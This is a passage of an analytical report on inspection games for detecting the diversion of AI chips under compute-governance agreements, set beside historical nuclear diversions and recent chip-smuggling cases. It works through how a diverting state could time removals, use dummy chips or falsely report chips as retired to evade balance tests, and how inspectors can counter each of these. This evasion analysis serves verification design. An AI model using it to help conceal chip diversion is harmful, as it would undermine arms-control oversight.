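where λ and μ are constants that make the two totals come out right. The state now takes 682, 1,887, 4,180 and 3,251 chips. The inspector's best test gives the four differences the weights λ + μ × tᵢ, which are in the ratio of about 13 : 9 : 5 : 1. Every plan that meets both of the state's requirements shifts this weighted sum by at least the same amount, so the plan and the test again form an equilibrium. The detection probability is 94%, compared with 70% for a state with no deadline.

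Impatience therefore hurts the state only if the inspector knows about it. If the inspector used these weights but the state was willing to wait, the state could take all 10,000 chips in year 4 with only a 15% chance of detection. An inspector who is unsure should stay with the plain sum and the early thresholds.

Using the chips creates a separate risk of detection. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and satellites can usually find an unhidden data center of that size by its cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips is much harder to distinguish from other buildings, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The 589 chips from the first two years of the best plan would be easy to hide. Most of the risk from satellites would begin in year 4, and the state could reduce it by spreading the chips over several sites.

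### How many chips are too many?

Chips have no agreed "significant quantity" comparable to the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium. CNAS used 10,000 chips as the number to detect because a leading AI cluster at the time needed thousands of chips or more. The draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set very different thresholds. Four of them limit the number of calculations in one training run, at values from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The computing power above which monitoring or licensing begins ranges from 16 to about 1,000 H100s, and two drafts also set ceilings at about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

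Whether the balance test is useful depends on the limit chosen. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ calculations, the limit in their draft. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would need 28 hours. Even the 118 chips from year 1 would reach the limit in a little over three months, so a state that wanted to break it could stop after its first small removal. For a limit of 10²⁷, the same 10,000 chips would need 3.2 years, so time would matter a great deal to the state. It could finish early in year 4 if it took all the chips at the start of year 1, but would finish near the end of year 6 if it followed the best plan for independent errors.

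The table shows how the detection probability in the example depends on the number of chips the state wants.

| Chips diverted | Independent errors | Common error added |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 31% |
| 20,000 | 99.6% | 73% |

If a state diverts 100 chips, the inspector would do about as well by raising alarms at random. A national balance with an error of half a percent can protect only against diversions on the scale of a large data center.

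Avenhaus assumed that a state's payoff doesn't depend on how much it diverts, and suspected that this assumption might fail for thieves inside a country. It also fails for states diverting chips, because every additional chip makes training faster. A state that fears detection could settle for 5,000 chips, split across the years in the same proportions, which the balance test would detect 29% of the time if the errors are independent.

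### Checking serial numbers

Inspectors of chips have an option that inspectors of plutonium solution lack. They can pick serial numbers from the register at random and ask to see those chips. CNAS gives the number of checks required:

checks = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

Here S is the number of chips on the register, N the number missing, and p the probability of picking at least one missing chip. With a million chips, 10,000 of them missing and p = 90%, the formula gives 229 checks. CNAS would do this twice a year and estimates that the program would cost about $11 million a year, nearly all of it for staff and other fixed costs.

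If 10,000 of the 800,000 listed chips are missing in year 4, 240 checks have a 95% probability of finding at least one of them. This is far better than the balance test, and checks in earlier years raise the probability further, since a chip missing in year 2 is still missing in year 4. Making 240 checks every year would detect the state's best plan against the balance test with a probability of 99.6%. Sampling gives the state another reason to wait. If it took all 10,000 chips in year 1, a tenth of that year's register would be missing, and the first round of checks would almost certainly detect the loss.

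The number of checks needed grows quickly as the number of missing chips shrinks. If 100 of 800,000 chips were missing, inspectors would need about 24,000 checks to have the same probability of discovering that at least one is missing.

Sampling works only if the state can't produce diverted chips on request. Avellar and Grunewald propose that owners send selected chips to a nearby embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, to show that the chips haven't left the country. This makes sense against smugglers, but a state that keeps its diverted chips at home could send them from the secret site. On average, only three of the 240 chips on the list would be at that site. Inspectors who suspect the state itself therefore have to draw the sample at the declared facility and look at the chips immediately.

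The state could also replace each chip with a dummy bearing a copied serial number. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether equipment works and, for stronger proof, verifying a running chip's identity with its built-in cryptographic key. If half of the dummies passed inspection, inspectors would need about 480 checks instead of 240.

If the state has reported the missing chips as broken, no number of checks helps, because those chips are no longer on the register and every chip still on it is where it should be. As with falsified plutonium records, a state that can make false entries has no reason to leave a gap between its records and what inspectors would find.

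However, inspectors can also detect false retirements by checking the broken chips, if the agreement requires states to keep them. Suppose the state retires 3,600 chips in year 4 and falsely reports another 7,529 diverted chips as retired, so that about two thirds of the reported retirements are false. An inspector who asks to see the remains of three chips, chosen at random from those reported as retired, has a 97% chance of picking at least one false entry. In year 1, when the state hides 118 diverted chips among 450 genuine retirements, 13 checks give a 95% chance of finding one.

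Under a stricter rule in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until inspectors have supervised its destruction. The state would have to present every chip it wanted to remove from the books, so retirements would no longer create uncertainty. The remaining risk is that inspectors accept a dummy or a cheaper type of chip in its place.

### Where to reduce uncertainty first

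Deliveries should come first, because an error in counting them can be larger than all the other errors combined. Epoch AI estimates chip sales mainly from company revenues and average prices. For Nvidia's Blackwell generation, its estimate through October 2025 was 2.54 million chips, about 15% below the 3 million that Nvidia's chief executive announced. In the four-year example, the stock grows by 400,000 chips in the last year. If an inspector estimated this inflow from outside with an error of 15%, or 60,000 chips, the detection probability for 10,000 missing chips would be about 7%. Factory records would remove most of that error, and there are few factories to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the advanced processors, and only three companies make the specialized memory they need.

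A state could also understate its opening stock. If it leaves 10,000 chips out of its first declaration, it never has to remove them, and no later balance will show them missing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. They expect further research to identify many of the rest, but that would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Inspectors can look for these chips in old sales records.

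For the declared stock, errors that repeat from year to year are the most important to reduce. In the example with both kinds of error, halving the independent errors raises the detection probability from 31% to 36%, while halving the common error raises it to 52% and removing it completely raises it to 70%. Supervised destruction would remove the common error for retirements. Without it, inspectors could estimate the failure rate by following a random sample of chips. If the rate is near 0.45%, observing about 720 chips for a year would give a standard error of a quarter of a percentage point, half the error assumed in the example. This would work only if the state could not treat the sampled chips more gently than the others.

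Provan and Zhu (2026), in *An Inspection Game for Monitor Design Against GNSS Timing Attacks*, model a saboteur who must shift the clocks of measuring devices in a power grid by a fixed total before the next audit, and a defender who decides how precise to make each monitor. They prove that the evidence an attack leaves equals the cost of its "cheapest innocent explanation", the least unusual combination of ordinary errors that would produce the same data. In their case study, it is better to put the more accurate backup clock on the side of the circuit where ordinary disturbances could otherwise explain more of the attack. For chips, the cheapest innocent explanation of a steady loss is a slightly higher failure rate, which suggests that money is better spent on ruling that out than on general bookkeeping.

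Among independent errors, the largest and latest affect detection most. Halving the error in year 4 alone raises the detection probability from 70% to 95%, while halving it in year 1 alone leaves the probability at 70%. An inspectorate with a fixed budget should therefore expand its staff at least as fast as the stock grows, rather than spend most of its money on reconciling the first declarations perfectly.

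Counting more precisely between years barely improves the test on the sum, because miscounts there cancel, but the precision of the final count matters. If the opening count were exact and the only errors were later miscounts, each with a standard deviation of 0.5% of the year-end stock, the state's best plan would be to take all 10,000 chips in year 4. The inspector would detect this 80% of the time, and could then recount the final stock to confirm whether chips were missing.

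## Have known diversions followed the predicted timing?

We can compare a real diversion with the models only if we know when the material left and which test the diverter had to pass, because the predicted timing depends on the test. Separate tests for each period favor many small removals, while a cumulative test with early thresholds favors waiting. If only the sum over all periods is tested, any timing is consistent with the models. The models make no prediction about timing if nobody compares the books with a physical count.

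The table lists three nuclear cases and two that involve AI chips. Only the first has both a known plan and a known accounting rule, and the last two rest mainly on allegations.

| Case | Amount | Removals | Time span | Accounts | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luch, Russia | 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium | about 21 to 30 | May to September 1992 | no alarm | arrest over suspected equipment theft |
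| NUMEC, Pennsylvania | over 90 kg of highly enriched uranium missing | unknown, possibly none | 1957 to 1965 | large gap in the overall balance | government inspection |
| North Korea | perhaps 6 to 13 kg of plutonium | not a removal from declared stock | before May 1992 | no earlier balance | analysis of product and waste |
| Server case, Southeast Asia | up to $2.5 billion of servers | unknown | 2024 to 2025 | replicas stood in for missing servers | US indictment in 2026 |
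| Megaspeed, Singapore | up to 50,000 chips | unknown, possibly none | 2023 to 2025 | imports exceeded the count | suspicious activity, then press reports |

### Small thefts at Podolsk

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. According to Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, he took 50 to 70 g at a time, which works out at 21 to 30 thefts in about five months.

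The institute's rules allowed for some "irretrievable loss" during processing. In PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon*, Smirnov recalls knowing that 3% of the recycled amount could disappear without arousing suspicion. He was well placed to judge this, since CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* notes that his job included weighing the uranium and accounting for it. The institute's accounting did not expose the theft. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* reports that police arrested him in October 1992 on suspicion of stealing equipment and found the uranium only after he was in custody.

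Spreading the diversion over small portions is how a diverter should behave when each balance has its own limit and nobody adds up the results. The portions were also fairly even, which is close to the best plan if all batches have similar errors. But small portions are also easier to carry out unseen, so the accounting rule may not have been his only reason for taking them.

Whether a cumulative test would have caught him depends on how well the institute knew its ordinary losses. Suppose these were independent between batches and averaged 1.5%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A single batch with a 3% loss would be only 1.5 standard deviations above average, but the mean of 25 such batches would be 7.5 standard deviations too high. If the institute did not know the ordinary average to better than one percentage point, however, the mean of even 25 batches would be only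 about 1.5 standard deviations too high, and combining them would hardly have helped.

The assumption of a fixed total M doesn't fit Smirnov's case. He wanted money for a stove and a refrigerator, as PBS reports, and he had no particular buyer. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, far more than he took. Every extra gram was worth something to him, so he resembles the thief in the salami-slicing model more than an operator who needs a critical mass. That model predicts that the thief slows down as suspicion grows, but nobody seems to have suspected Smirnov of taking uranium.

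### A loss that built up over eight years

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) processed uranium at Apollo, Pennsylvania. In 1965 more than 200 pounds (about 90 kg) of its weapons-grade uranium turned out to be missing, according to FAS's *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010).

An NRC document attributes the gap to process losses that had accumulated at about 11 kg a year since the plant opened in 1957. The plant had understated its losses on individual contracts. The shortage emerged when the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US nuclear regulator, inspected the plant at a time of low inventory.

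If this account is right, the contracts were like separate balances that each looked acceptable, and the inspection was like a test on their sum. The low inventory also helped, because a small stock usually has a small counting error, and the closing count is one of the two that don't cancel in the overall balance.

The total doesn't show when the uranium went missing or whether anyone took it. Some officials suspected that the company's founder had conspired to send it to Israel. He denied it, and numerous government investigations never found proof, according to the Valley News Dispatch. A secret review for Congress in 1978 didn't settle the matter either. Because the timing of any diversion is unknown, the case can't be used to test the models.

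The NRC document also shows that regulators can accept a sizable loss when a process is unfamiliar. About 6 kg of plutonium was missing from some 750 kg used to make fuel rods, and the Atomic Energy Commission accepted this as within the expected limits because nobody had made that type of fuel before. The missing plutonium was only 0.8% of the total, but three quarters of what the IAEA now counts as a significant quantity.

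### Plutonium that never entered the books

North Korea is the only one of the five cases in which inspectors found that a state had given them a false account of its stock. It submitted its first report on its nuclear material on 4 May 1992, and IAEA inspections began the same month. North Korean officials presented less than 100 g of plutonium and said it came from a single round of reprocessing in 1990, according to an account published by the United Nations.

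The inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste solutions, and the two didn't match, according to the IAEA. The analysis pointed to several rounds of reprocessing, so North Korea must have separated more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA couldn't tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) put the possible total at 6 to 13 kg, at least 60 times the declared amount.

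No later balance could have revealed this plutonium, as with chips left out of a first declaration, and the models of timing don't apply to it. Chemical analysis let the inspectors distinguish several rounds of reprocessing from one, which a balance can't do.

### Two large chip cases

The largest prosecution over AI chips so far concerns servers containing Nvidia chips. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025 on behalf of the defendants, who had many of the servers shipped to China. One defendant pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

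Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That is a fifth of the two-year total in about three weeks, roughly seven times the average weekly rate of purchases. This pattern is closer to an abrupt diversion than to a steady one. The shipments also followed new US export restrictions in April 2025, which increased the incentive to smuggle.

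The manufacturer audited the storage sites in August 2025, and the Department of Commerce also inspected the buyer. Prosecutors allege that by the time of the audit, the real servers had been removed and replaced with thousands of non-working replicas.

These inspections checked whether items were present, so the diverter could not use measurement errors to conceal a removal, and the theorem about inventory differences doesn't apply. Games in which a visit can miss a violation are a closer comparison. In those games, the operator starts earlier if a visit is less likely to find anything, so a smuggler who trusts the replicas has little reason to wait. The alleged burst three months before the audit is consistent with this, but a smuggler with a paying customer would probably ship at once even without inspections.

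The second case comes closer to a material balance. Megaspeed is a cloud computing company in Singapore that rents out Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation according to which the company imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia's site inspections counted about 86,000:

136,000 imported − 86,000 counted = 50,000 missing

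If the standard deviation were 0.5% of imports, or 680 chips, the gap would be more than 70 standard deviations, so no statistical test is needed. The dispute is about whether the count was complete. In November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be. A month later it said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but not how many chips it found. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, adds that two of the eight data center operators Nvidia said it had visited reported having no Megaspeed hardware.

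Bloomberg also found that the figure Nvidia gave US officials for chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. If the same chips were missing from Nvidia's inspection count, the balance between its sales records and that count would have closed, and an inspector would have needed import records to find the gap.

US authorities opened the investigation in 2024 because of suspicious activity, not because of the count, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company on site in June 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that summer. Nvidia's chief executive later told the Senate that Megaspeed had been unwilling to let Nvidia's staff inspect some boxes, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't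 open some boxes*. Nobody has published dates for when the missing chips left, if they did, so their timing can't be compared with any plan.

The two cases may overlap. In December 2026 prosecutors expanded the server indictment and alleged that some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

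### Consignments or a trickle?

Estimates of the number of chips smuggled to China vary widely. Epoch AI's median estimate through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power), with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An earlier estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk was 452,000, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. For 2024 alone, CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

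The server case and Megaspeed account for about 130,000 (83%) of the roughly 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Most of the other entries are far smaller, ranging from 10,000 chips down to six that a student brought in, and include a Florida case with 400 A100s.

There is also evidence of diversion in small quantities over time. The research group C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each. At $25,000 per H100, the price implied by some of the cases on Epoch AI's list, that is about 11 chips per shipment. Reporters who contacted sellers in China in 2024 heard of similar quantities, a few dozen chips a month from many sellers. They also heard of orders for 200 or 300 chips and one for 2,000.

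A large operation can consist of many small consignments. The public record of the server case gives yearly purchases and one burst but doesn't list shipments, so it can't show whether the buyers split their orders to attract less attention.

In one case on the list, a broker's order for about 2,400 chips, worth $120 million, was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation. If small orders aren't inspected, a smuggler should split a large one, just as a diverter spreads a diversion across periods when each has its own threshold. This buyer didn't split the order, and Epoch AI still includes the chips among those allegedly smuggled. Perhaps the buyer didn't know the rule, or expected the inspection to find nothing.

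Smuggled computing power tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates. Removals also rise from year to year in the example of a state with a growing chip stock, because the inspector's errors grow with the stock. But smuggling rose because buyers wanted more chips, newer chips were more powerful, and the United States had tightened its controls, not because of an inspector's test.

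Some form of inspection did exist. Fortune (2025) cites a December 2024 report that Nvidia had asked Dell and Super Micro to verify that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. But smugglers sometimes knew about inspections in advance and prepared for them, as Allen told a US House committee. These inspections had no fixed false alarm probability and didn't carry differences forward from one period to the next. For most of the smuggled chips, there is no sign that anyone closed a material balance, so these cases can't test the theorem.

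### Who gets caught

We know of these cases because someone detected them, so they may not resemble the ones that succeeded. Of the 181 trafficking incidents that the IAEA had confirmed when Atomic Archive compiled its list, 17 involved highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Police investigations uncovered the first three thefts or seizures listed, from 1992 and 1993. If accounting tests rarely catch anyone, either few people divert material or those who do are good at staying below the thresholds, and we can't determine which from a list of arrests.

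The Luch case is less distorted in one respect, because an arrest for stealing equipment doesn't depend on how well the thief had matched the uranium thefts to the accounting rule. But frequent thefts are more likely to be discovered by accident. If each trip out of the building had a 1% chance of exposing the thief, 25 trips would have a 22% chance. Cases found by accident will therefore overrepresent protracted diversions.

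For chips, the bias probably runs the other way, because a company that spends billions leaves more orders, customs entries and warehouse leases than someone who hides a dozen chips in a mixed shipment. Based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the diverted computing power (range 10% to 80%). The 83% share of the two largest cases is therefore a poor guide to how undetected chips travel.

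The motives also differ from those in the models. Smugglers sell chips for money and have reason to deliver quickly, whereas a state building a secret stockpile might wait for years. A state can also control its own records and keep inspectors away from a site, which an employee like Smirnov can't. The fact that thieves take small amounts is therefore weak evidence that governments would do the same. The one state among the five cases avoided the problem of timing by leaving the plutonium out of its declaration.

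An experiment could provide evidence that the known cases lack, because the experimenter would know both the inspector's test and the diversion plan. The 1985 simulations only partly filled this gap, since their simulated diverters followed fixed patterns instead of reacting to the inspector. If volunteers played the operator of the four-period plant, the inspector would need to be able to learn their habits and adjust the test, because their choices against a fixed test on the sum would not be evidence for or against the theorem.

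Even then, players would learn the best plan slowly from experience. An inspector who knows the diverter's plan is only two percentage points more likely to detect an even split than the best plan, so a player would need thousands of rounds of each to notice the difference. Players would learn much sooner that taking all 6 kg in one year is dangerous. A real diverter has only a few attempts at most, so it could learn from experience to avoid large removals but would have to calculate the best plan.
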